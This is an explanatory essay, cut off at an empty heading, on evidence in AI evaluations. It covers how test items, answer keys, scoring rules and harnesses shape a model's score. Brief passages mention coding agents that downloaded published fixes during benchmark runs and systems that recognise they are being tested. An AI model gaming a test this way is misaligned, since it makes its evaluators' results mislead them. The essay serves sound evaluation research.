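# Evidence in AI evaluations that does and does not depend on the evaluated system's behaviour

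## What the distinction is and how to apply it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system inputs, records what it does with them and judges the result against a standard. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, government institutes test for dangerous abilities, and firms check whether a product can take over a piece of work. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, so that people can decide how to use them.

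Any AI evaluation draws on two kinds of information. The first is the same whichever system takes the test, and includes the wording of the questions, the correct answers and the number of options under each question. The second comes only from running a particular system and observing what it does. The figures that people quote from evaluations nearly always mix the two, so an error in the questions can be mistaken for a weakness in the system.

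### From a property to a score

An invented example makes the steps concrete. A team of evaluators wants to know how much chemistry a certain language model knows.

The team begins by choosing the property to measure, which measurement specialists call the construct. Chemistry knowledge is a capability, something a system can do. Other evaluations measure propensities, or what a system tends to do, such as telling the truth when a lie would be convenient. The team must also decide whether the evaluated system is a model alone or a model with its tools and surrounding software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says explicitly that a test of an "agent" is a test of the model and that software together.

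Items are the individual questions, problems or tasks in a test. The chemistry test has 200 items, each with four options and one correct choice. For each item, the team writes down a reference answer (often called the ground truth), which here is a letter from A to D. The team also chooses a scoring rule, the procedure that turns a response into a score. In this test, a response scores one point if its letter matches the reference answer and zero otherwise. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule that many evaluators reuse.

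The team then runs the system using a program called a harness, which presents the items, supplies any tools and records what happens. One attempt at one item is a trial, and the complete record of a trial is a transcript. The model's performance depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training or number of attempts that evaluators use to bring out what it can do or tends to do.

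Scoring produces response data, a table of how each system did on each item. With one system and one trial per item, the table for the chemistry test is a single row of 200 ones and zeros. The row contains 150 ones, so the system scored 75%.

The team still needs a standard to interpret the 75%. A short note from the research programme AI Safety Camp, *What is the difference between Evaluation, Characterization, Experiments, and Observations?*, uses "evaluation" only for a measurement joined to a normative criterion, a statement of what counts as good. It calls the measurement alone a "characterization". By that definition, the 75% becomes an evaluation once somebody adds a criterion, such as a pass mark of 70%. In practice, people often leave the criterion unstated and still call the measurement an evaluation.

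This order is a simplification, because real projects return to earlier steps. The US standards institute NIST, announcing draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list the elements of an evaluation in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* but decline to put them in sequence. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to start with small runs, to adjust prompts between runs where the objective calls for it, and sometimes to refine the scoring criteria for open-ended answers after seeing early outputs.

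### The causal definition

The distinction comes from Maxime Riché, Jaime Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy Of AI System Evaluations*. They call information "evaluee-independent" when its generation is "not causally connected to the AI system evaluated", as with test inputs, ground truths and logical constraints. This information can come from a person, a scientific procedure, a sensor or another AI system. Evaluee-dependent information is what evaluators gather from the system under test, such as the text it generates or its internal state while it runs. In a separate analysis stage, evaluators combine the two, typically by comparing the system's answers with the ground truth.

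The taxonomy has no official standing. Its authors wrote it at the start of 2024 as part of an AI Safety Camp project and released it as a work in progress. They said they were "not especially satisfied" with its quality and had no plans to continue. The guidance from NIST and the International Network sorts its advice by stage of work instead. The causal definition is still worth adopting because it depends on how a piece of information came about, which an outsider can often check.

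Plainer names help. System-independent evidence is information whose production the evaluated system did not cause. Behaviour-dependent evidence is information that somebody obtained by running the evaluated system and observing what it did. The latter is narrower than "evaluee-dependent information", under which the taxonomy also puts predictions from a mere description of a system and information from its training. (The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar-sounding phrase, "model-independent information", with a use of its own.)

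A person's job title doesn't reliably show whether the evidence they produce depends on the system's behaviour. Carro and colleagues distinguish the annotator, who labels a test set before the run, from the evaluator, who judges the system's outputs, but they note that the literature often calls both "annotators". If one chemist writes an answer key and later marks a model's essays, only the answer key is system-independent.

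### A question that sorts the evidence

Readers can apply the definition by asking whether a piece of information would be the same if the evaluators had tested a different system and kept everything else unchanged, including the people, the date and the purpose of the test. A coincidental match does not make a result independent of the system's behaviour. Another model might also get 150 items right, but each score would still depend on the answers that model gave.

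That question alone is not enough, because some facts change with the system even though nobody needs to run it to learn them. It therefore helps to ask a second question, whether somebody had to run an AI system to get the evidence. Together the two questions give four classes. The table applies them to the chemistry test.

| Piece of evidence | Same if the evaluators had tested another system? | Did somebody run an AI system to get it? | Class |
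|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the 200 questions | Yes | No | Independent of every AI system |
| Answer key | Yes | No | Independent of every AI system |
| Guessing rate (25%) | Yes | No | Independent of every AI system |
| Score of human chemists on the test | Yes | No | Independent of every AI system |
| Scores of earlier models on the test | Yes | Yes, other systems | Dependent on other systems' behaviour |
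| Computing power used in training | No | No | About the evaluated system, but not its behaviour |
| Transcript | No | Yes | Dependent on the evaluated system's behaviour |
| Score (75%) | No | Yes | Dependent on the evaluated system's behaviour |
| Rank on a leaderboard | No | Yes, the evaluated system and others | Dependent on the evaluated system's behaviour |

The rows for the questions and the key are based on the assumption that people wrote them. If the team had asked another AI model to draft the items, they would depend on that model's behaviour but would still be system-independent with respect to the model under test.

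The guessing rate follows from the test's format. A person or system that picks one of four letters at random on 200 questions can expect to get 50 right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, treat this as a property of the item. They call it unguessability and rate it from 0, where the question gives the answer away, to 100, for a good open-ended question. Nobody can tell from the test paper how often the evaluated system actually guessed.

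A human baseline, the score that people get on the same items, is behavioural evidence about people, so it does not depend on how the evaluated system behaves. A group of chemists, for example, would have scored the same whichever model was tested afterwards. The International Network recommends such baselines for interpreting a result, since a score of 10% may be strong on one test and poor on another.

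Earlier models' scores are the evidence most likely to cause confusion, because they are behavioural data and yet system-independent. Evaluators use them both to compare systems and to estimate how difficult test items are. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together from a table of responses. If a team estimates difficulty from twenty earlier models and only then tests a twenty-first, the estimates do not depend on the new model's behaviour. However, Zhou and colleagues object that estimates of this kind "strongly depend on the employed population of systems and benchmarks". They instead use demand levels, which rate how much of a given ability an item requires. A rater assigns these by examining the item itself.

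A leaderboard rank depends on both the evaluated system and its rivals. The chemistry model can drop from third place to fifth while its score stays at 75%, because two stronger models have joined the leaderboard. A fall in rank therefore does not show that the system has got worse.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, differs from model to model, but it is on record before anyone tests the model. The same is true of what Carro and colleagues call identity conditions: name, version, architecture, parameters, and whether the model is a base model or a fine-tuned variant. Such facts identify the system a result is about and can support a prediction about its knowledge of chemistry, since larger models tend to know more, but they do not show that it answered any question correctly.

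The question also helps identify evidence that looks independent of the system's behaviour but isn't. A pass mark of 70% is system-independent if the team fixed it in advance. If they chose it after seeing the 75% score, it depends on the behaviour it is used to judge. This is one reason for preregistration, which the International Network describes as documenting and approving the experiments before evaluators start work on the model. The same problem arises when evaluators revise scoring criteria after reading early outputs, and in adaptive tests, where earlier answers determine which item comes next.

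System-independent evidence can still be flawed. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the evaluated system's training data. A contaminated item is still system-independent because its wording is the same for every system, but a correct answer to it may reflect memory rather than the understanding the evaluators hoped to find. Test awareness, a system's recognition that it is probably being tested, affects behavioural evidence, since even complete and accurate transcripts may poorly represent how the system acts in other settings.

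### Independent evidence and independent evaluators

People discussing AI policy also use "independent" to describe evaluators who do not work for the developer. The International Network wrote its guidance for such third-party evaluators. In 2026, NIST launched a programme to test models on previously unseen data. The trade outlet PYMNTS, in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, linked the programme to policymakers' growing emphasis on "independent testing".

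An evaluator's independence concerns who does the work and what interests they have. Causal independence concerns where a piece of information comes from, and evidence can have either kind without the other. An impartial laboratory that runs the chemistry model and reads its transcripts is collecting behaviour-dependent evidence. A chemist employed by the developer who writes an exam without regard to any particular model is producing system-independent evidence. Her employment still matters because it gives her a motive to let the model's behaviour influence the exam. If she tries out 400 questions on her employer's model and keeps the 200 that suit it, the selection depends on the model's behaviour, even though the wording of each question still does not. An outside evaluator can guard against this by choosing the questions or checking how the developer chose them. Keeping the questions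 secret guards against a different problem, contamination, regardless of who wrote them.

### Why 75% is a joint product

The table puts the score among the evidence that depends on the evaluated system's behaviour, and so it does. It does not depend on that behaviour alone. Written out, the calculation is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} s(r_i, k_i)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the system's response to item *i*, *k*ᵢ is the reference answer, and *s* is the scoring rule, which gives 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Only the responses come from the system. The key, the rule and the choice of these 200 items were there before it, and a change in any of them can move the score while the system stays exactly as it is.

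If the answer key has the wrong letter for six items, and the system chose the correct option on all six, the corrected score is 156 out of 200, or 78%. Scoring rules can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ²-bench, under the scoring rule as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

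The score also depends on the question format. If the system could answer *K* of the 200 questions without the options and picked at random on the rest, its expected score would be *K* + (200 − *K*)/4. For a score of 150, *K* is about 133, so the same system would score roughly 67% with the options removed, since lucky guesses would then be very unlikely. Real models don't guess this evenly, because partial knowledge lets them rule out some options, so the 133 is more an illustration than an estimate.

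A system's score also depends on the mix of items in the test. Suppose a test has 120 items classed as easy and 80 classed as hard, and the system gets 114 of the easy ones (95%) and 36 of the hard ones (45%), for a total of 150 correct answers, or 75%. On a test with 80 easy and 120 hard items, the same success rates would give 130 correct answers, or 65%. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe aggregate scores as "a function of the benchmark and the AI system". They give the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That figure does not provide an informed estimate of the model's success on a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the same distinction using terms from psychological testing, in which capability is a property of the system, difficulty is a property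 of the item, and performance results from their interaction.

The responses also depend on how the model is tested, so the 75% is a result for this system in this set-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation the model may use while answering, and that these often differ in real use.

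Benchmarks deal with part of the problem by holding the test constant. The reasoning, as Burden and colleagues explain it, is that if conditions are the same for every system, differences in responses must come from the systems. If a second model gets 140 of the same 200 items right, the format and mix of items cannot by themselves explain the five-percentage-point gap. But constant conditions do not make faults cancel out. The first system knew the answers to the six items with wrong letters in the key, so it lost six marks. A weaker model that got those items wrong anyway would have lost nothing, so the faulty key narrows the gap between the two.

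The 75% can also estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on this fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. The point estimate can be 75% for both, but the uncertainty differs. For generalized accuracy, a simple standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. Here it is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 69% to 81%. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed rather than randomly drawn, and the only uncertainty is whether the system would answer them the same way again. Running the system many more times can nearly eliminate that uncertainty, but it cannot show that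 the 200 items are a fair sample of chemistry, which depends on how the team chose them.

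## How questions and reference answers are made before any system is run

The chemistry team made most of the choices behind its 75% figure before it ran anything, and a mistake in any of them affects the results of every system tested later. Official guidance gives little help at this stage. The best-practice document from the International Network, or NAAIMES, does not cover how to build evaluations.

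Much of the evidence comes from reviews of published benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models, and used an AI model to screen out irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 and coded the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Two experts coded the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, and they describe peer-reviewed work up to 2024, not companies' internal tests.

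### Defining the property

"Chemistry knowledge" could mean recalling facts, balancing equations or predicting how two compounds will react. If the team never chooses, the questions will test a mixture, and nobody will know what a score of 75% measures. In their review, Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of papers defined what they set out to measure, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, which is for general readers, that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. This summarises the review loosely, since 22% of the papers gave no definition and another 37% gave a contested one.

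Even with a good definition, items can require abilities that the team did not mean to test. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is meant to test reasoning, but a system also needs to read well and calculate accurately. Its creators gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues prefer to build the fix into the test by letting a system answer with an expression such as 12 × 7, which the scoring program then works out. Otherwise, two teams with different set-ups will get different scores from the same model. Similarly, about a fifth of the benchmarks asked for structured data formats such as JSON, and a model that handles the format badly can appear to lack knowledge of the subject.

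### Choosing which tasks to sample

The 200 chemistry questions stand for a much larger set that the team could have asked. To generalise to that set, the team has to define it, for example as all questions covered by a first-year university syllabus, and then choose questions from it by some rule. It could choose at random within each topic, with the number of questions per topic proportional to teaching time.

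In the review, only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using data that is already available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with convenience sampling using AIME, a mathematics competition. Candidates sit it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers, where language models perform poorly.

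*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests models on professional work. The team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector it picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital, which gave 44 occupations. Professionals then supplied at least 30 tasks for each occupation and matched them against an official list of what people in that occupation do. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public.

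An outsider can see from this description that GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, and tasks that involve talking to other people. They can also see that a plain average counts a small occupation as much as a large one, because every occupation supplies five of the public tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces an extension, *GDPWorks*, which adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations, with a median time of 4.0 hours per task compared with 2.34 for GDPval. The paper states that *GDPWorks* is not a GDP-weighted sample.

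GDPval used GPT-4o to judge which tasks were digital, and later tested GPT-4o. Under the causal definition, the choice of occupations is therefore not strictly system-independent for that one model, although it is hard to see how the labels would have helped it.

A broad sample of questions can still fail to measure the intended property. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) treats this as a problem of content validity, which is whether a test covers all the relevant cases, and uses mathematical olympiad problems as its example. Olympiad problems involve reasoning, but they may not cover enough of what people mean by "reasoning", and adding more of them won't settle whether they do.

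### Writing, collecting or generating the items

The benchmarks in the review most often used new items written by hand (43.3%) or data from existing benchmarks (42.6%), and 31.2% used items generated with a language model. These percentages add up to more than 100% because two-thirds of the benchmarks drew on more than one source.

The quality of handwritten items depends on their writers and reviewers. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and had to pass an interview and a quiz. Each task went through at least three human reviews. Reusing existing items is cheaper, but the new evaluation then keeps the original sampling choices, and the items are more likely to be in training data already. Some teams keep only the items that current AI systems fail, so the selection depends on those systems' behaviour.

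Caban (2026) warns in *Measurement Without Validity* that a language model used to generate test items may overproduce certain task types, difficulty levels or phrasings. Reviewers who check the items one at a time can approve every one without noticing that the set is unbalanced.

A template is a more controlled way to generate items. Suppose the chemistry team writes: "How many grams of sodium chloride do you need to make *V* litres of a solution with *c* moles per litre?" The answer is *c* × *V* × 58.44, because one mole of sodium chloride weighs 58.44 grams. Each time the template is used, the harness draws new values, such as *V* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, and computes the answer, in this case 58.44 grams. Memorising the answer to last month's version then doesn't help a system, though it can still learn the pattern.

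If a template's formula is wrong, every item made from it is wrong. If the harness also generates the wrong options, it might produce one by leaving the volume out of the formula, as a careless student might. Whenever it draws *V* = 1, that option equals the correct answer, and the item has two correct choices. Different systems may also get different values, so that luck accounts for part of the gap between their scores. The team can avoid this by drawing the values once and giving every system the same set.

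### Establishing the reference answers

The correct answer to each question has to come from a person or some other source. These sources differ in how they can be wrong and in when their answers become available.

| Source of truth | Benchmark | How the truth comes about | When | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists write each question with its answer | Before the run | A specialist may be wrong, and few people can check |
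| Expert judgement | GDPval | Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's | After the run | Professionals disagree about quality |
| Calculation | GSM8K | Arithmetic gives a single number | Before the run | The wording may allow another reading |
| Calculation | DyVal | A program builds each reasoning problem and computes its answer | During the run | An error in the program recurs in many items |
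| Physical measurement | CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures | Laboratories determine the structures by experiment | Usually before the run, but unpublished | Measurement error |
| Later events | ForecastBench | Organisers wait to see what happens | After the run | Slow, and some outcomes are ambiguous |
| Another AI system | AlpacaEval | An AI judge compares the response with another model's | After the run | The judge has biases of its own |
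| None | ParaRel | A program checks whether a model completes paraphrases of one statement alike | Never | Consistent errors pass |

Evidence that becomes available only after a system is run may or may not depend on that system. The answer to a ForecastBench question becomes known after the model makes its forecast, but an election result or share price would normally be the same whichever model made the forecast. A GDPval verdict also comes after the run, but it is a judgement of a particular piece of work and could not exist without that work. GDPval also has a standard that does not depend on the system, the human expert's version of the task, which existed before any model attempted the task.

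GDPval also measures how consistent expert judgement is. When two professionals compared the same pieces of work, they agreed 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, they would agree half the time by chance, so they got a little over 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The team also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, close to the human figure. But a grader can't do much better than the people it imitates, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

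Tests without a source of truth take little work to make because nobody has to write an answer key, but they support the weakest claims about correctness. For example, a model that answered "B" to every chemistry question would be perfectly consistent, whether or not its answers were correct.

### Fixing the scoring rule

A team that has a reference answer must still decide which responses count as matching it. If the reference answer is "B", the team must decide whether "The answer is (B)" earns the point. If it is 58.44 grams, the team must decide whether to accept 58.4 or 58. Carro and colleagues separate closed tasks, where a system picks from given options, from open ones, where it produces something new. The decision is easy for closed tasks, which helps explain their popularity. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

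An exact rule can still measure the wrong thing. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark. This can happen when the correct response to a customer's request is to leave a booking unchanged. The rule is applied only to the final state of the booking, so an agent that does nothing gets the same result as one that correctly refuses. Like the 25% for guessing on the chemistry test, the 38% is a baseline that developers could have found before testing any real system.

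*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% scored safety only as pass or fail. Under this scoring, a mildly rude reply and working instructions for a weapon each count as one failure, so a system with five trivial failures looks worse than a system with one catastrophic failure.

Results are also hard to compare when teams write their own rules. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a programme for testing models on unseen data, addresses this by giving all participants the same data, metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). In its first tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

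### Checking whether reviewers agree

Before the chemistry team chooses 200 items, two chemists review 400 drafts and mark each "pass" or "fail". Each chemist passes 320 drafts, or 80%. Both pass 300 and both fail 60, so they agree on 360, or 90%.

That sounds better than it is, because two reviewers who pass most items will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

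Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each chemist handed out passes at random, at the same rate as before. Both would pass an item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So *p*ₑ is 0.68, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.22}{0.32} \approx 0.69$$

The chemists achieved about 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had passed 95% of the drafts and they had still agreed on 90%, chance alone would predict 90.5% agreement, and kappa would be slightly below zero. The 90% agreement would then be no evidence that they were applying a common standard.

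Cohen's kappa fits this case because the same two chemists sorted every draft into unordered categories. For larger or rotating panels, or when ratings are missing, Caban recommends other statistics, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. He also objects to a familiar scale on which anything above 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement. The scale was designed for human raters in the behavioural sciences and has no special authority for AI evaluation. Caban proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. For the two chemists, alpha is almost the same as kappa, at 0.69, which meets the minimum for exploratory work but not the other two.

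Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement, so readers have nothing to compare with such thresholds. He picked the papers to illustrate the main types of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

High agreement between reviewers would not make the items correct. Two chemists who learned the same outdated value from the same textbook will both pass an item that gives that value as its reference answer. Agreement shows that reviewers apply a standard consistently, but separate evidence is needed that the standard is right.

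### What the dataset reveals without a run

Once the items, the key and the scoring rule are in place, anyone who has them can work out a good deal before a system sees the test. The simplest result is how far luck can carry a guesser above or below the expected 50. The number of lucky hits follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$$

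About 95% of guessers would get between 38 and 62 answers right, so 60 correct answers are little evidence that a system knows any chemistry. A score of 150, however, is about 16 standard deviations above the mean for guessing.

That calculation assumes random picks, but an uneven answer key can allow a higher score. If the correct letter is C on 80 of the 200 questions, a program that always answers C scores 40%, well above what random guessing could plausibly reach. The team can check for this in a minute by counting the letters in the key, and can fix it by shuffling the options. It can also look for duplicate questions, check whether the longest option tends to be correct, and count the questions on each topic. If only five questions concern electrochemistry, each one moves the electrochemistry score by 20 percentage points. Raters can also assign demand levels from the text alone.

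In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of inspection to a collection of popular benchmarks, to measure how far they cover 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the EU's Code of Practice. They chose six benchmarks, mainly based on what five large developers report, and collected 194,955 questions from them. MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, another 30%. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The team then tried three AI models as labellers and used the one that best matched the experts (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities) to label all the questions.

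Over 100,000 questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact). Only 31 concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five concerned autonomy. The model identified none about evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

The large counts are less reliable than the small ones. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU items, which qualify because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. The MMLU total of 115,700 appears to count the whole public download, which is mostly auxiliary training material, while the test has about 14,000 questions. The kappa values are weak evidence about the rare categories. If hacking appears in 31 of 194,955 questions, a sample of 597 would contain 0.1 of them on average, so the experts had almost no chance to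 check that label. Still, the main finding would be overturned only if the labeller had missed a great many questions, and nobody would expect exam questions to test whether a model evades oversight.

The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, and they acknowledge that developers also commission specialised evaluations, often in confidence. Newer tests have filled some of the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks and finds that most of its risk categories now have some that address them directly. These counts can overstate coverage, though. Nine of the 40 address the safety of several agents working together, but all nine use closed test environments with restricted tools. None of the 40 tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when the software condenses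 a long history to save space. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, reports that the best-known ones cluster around risks that are familiar or easy to test.

A benchmark's name can also suggest broader coverage than its items provide. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this problem. A user describes a purpose in plain words, an AI model turns the description into sample questions, and the tool retrieves the items closest in meaning from a pool of 70,000. A second AI step then discards irrelevant results. To measure coverage, the researchers took 20 skills, wrote six variants of each, and counted how many of the retrieved items an AI judge called relevant. The share was 87% for writing a function in Python and 10% for the same task in Go, another programming language. Someone who needs Go programs can therefore learn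 little from a general score for "code generation".

These shares describe search results, not the make-up of the pool, and they depend on the AI judge. Ten practitioners checked the tool's results separately, and their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa between 0.10 and 0.29). They mostly disagreed over whether an item was "relevant" or "partially relevant", the distinction the coverage count relies on. However, a plain keyword search showed the same trends, so the gap between Python and Go is probably real even if the exact figures are imprecise.

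Reading the items cannot show how systems will do on them. Diddee and colleagues had to run eight models to find that, for some purposes, items people had judged relevant ranked the models very differently from the established benchmark. On Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom when they had to complete passages instead. Likewise, the chemistry test may have a flawless key and questions that fairly sample the syllabus, but a system's score could be anything from 0 to 200 until somebody runs the system on the test.

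## How observations of the evaluated system are produced and scored

Running the chemistry test involves nearly as many choices as writing it did. The team has to fix the system's version and settings, bring out what the system can do, present the 200 items through a harness and keep a record. It may repeat some or all of the trials before it scores the record and adds up the results.

### Fixing the system and its settings

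A model's name does not fully identify the system tested. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, attaches each piece of evidence to a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. If one of these changes, someone has to check whether the old evidence still applies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to access a finished product the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, but in an isolated environment so that the test cannot affect live services.

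Some settings are easy to overlook, such as the chat template, the layout that separates the user's words from the model's. Chat models learn to expect a particular template, and El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a model may fail dramatically when evaluators use a different one or plain text. A team testing chemistry knowledge that made this mistake would attribute failures caused by formatting to ignorance of chemistry.

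Internet access is another such setting. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

### Eliciting what the system can do

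Evaluators usually want the system's best performance when they test a capability, but they want its ordinary behaviour when they test a propensity, so a prompt that pushes it towards one answer spoils a propensity test. In a capability test, a correct answer shows that the system can solve the item with those settings, unless it made a lucky guess or had memorised the test, but a wrong answer does not show that the system lacks the capability, because a better prompt or more time might have helped.

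The number of attempts also changes what a score means. Suppose the chemistry model always answers 100 of the questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 75% with one attempt per item. If the team gives it three attempts and counts an item as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score rises to about 94%. If all three must succeed, it is about 56%. Counting any success is suitable when somebody can check the answers and keep a good one, while requiring all three to succeed is suitable when every failure does damage.

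### What the harness changes

The largest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules players must work out for themselves. The score measures how efficiently a system plays compared with people, not the share of games it solves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for OpenAI's model from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, each from a different harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it.

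ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores are the best results from each column, so they differ in effort as well as harness. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points. Effort strongly affects scores in the Standard harness and hardly affects them in the other, though even in the Standard harness the model did worse with low effort than with none.

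Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it.

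Astra's two scores serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

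Coding tests show smaller and less regular effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 under two harnesses on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Such differences are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness's agent strategy moved GPT-4o's result by as much as four tasks out of 15 on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, but the noise from running each task only once was about two tasks.

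Liu and Han therefore used unchanged reruns as the baseline when they tested seven models in three coding harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one. On a larger set of 447 tasks, which four of the models attempted, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses. The choice of harness did have a real effect in some cases. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led one of them, mini-SWE-agent, by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

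When the effect of the harness depends on the model, statisticians call this an interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses with three trials per task. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. That supports choosing the model first, but an average can hide a large harness effect for a particular model on a particular test.

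A likely reason that ARC-AGI-3 differs from most of the coding results is that the Standard harness does not give the model its earlier reasoning, which the model relies on. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B fits this pattern, because it coincided with responses that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue.

### Recording what happened

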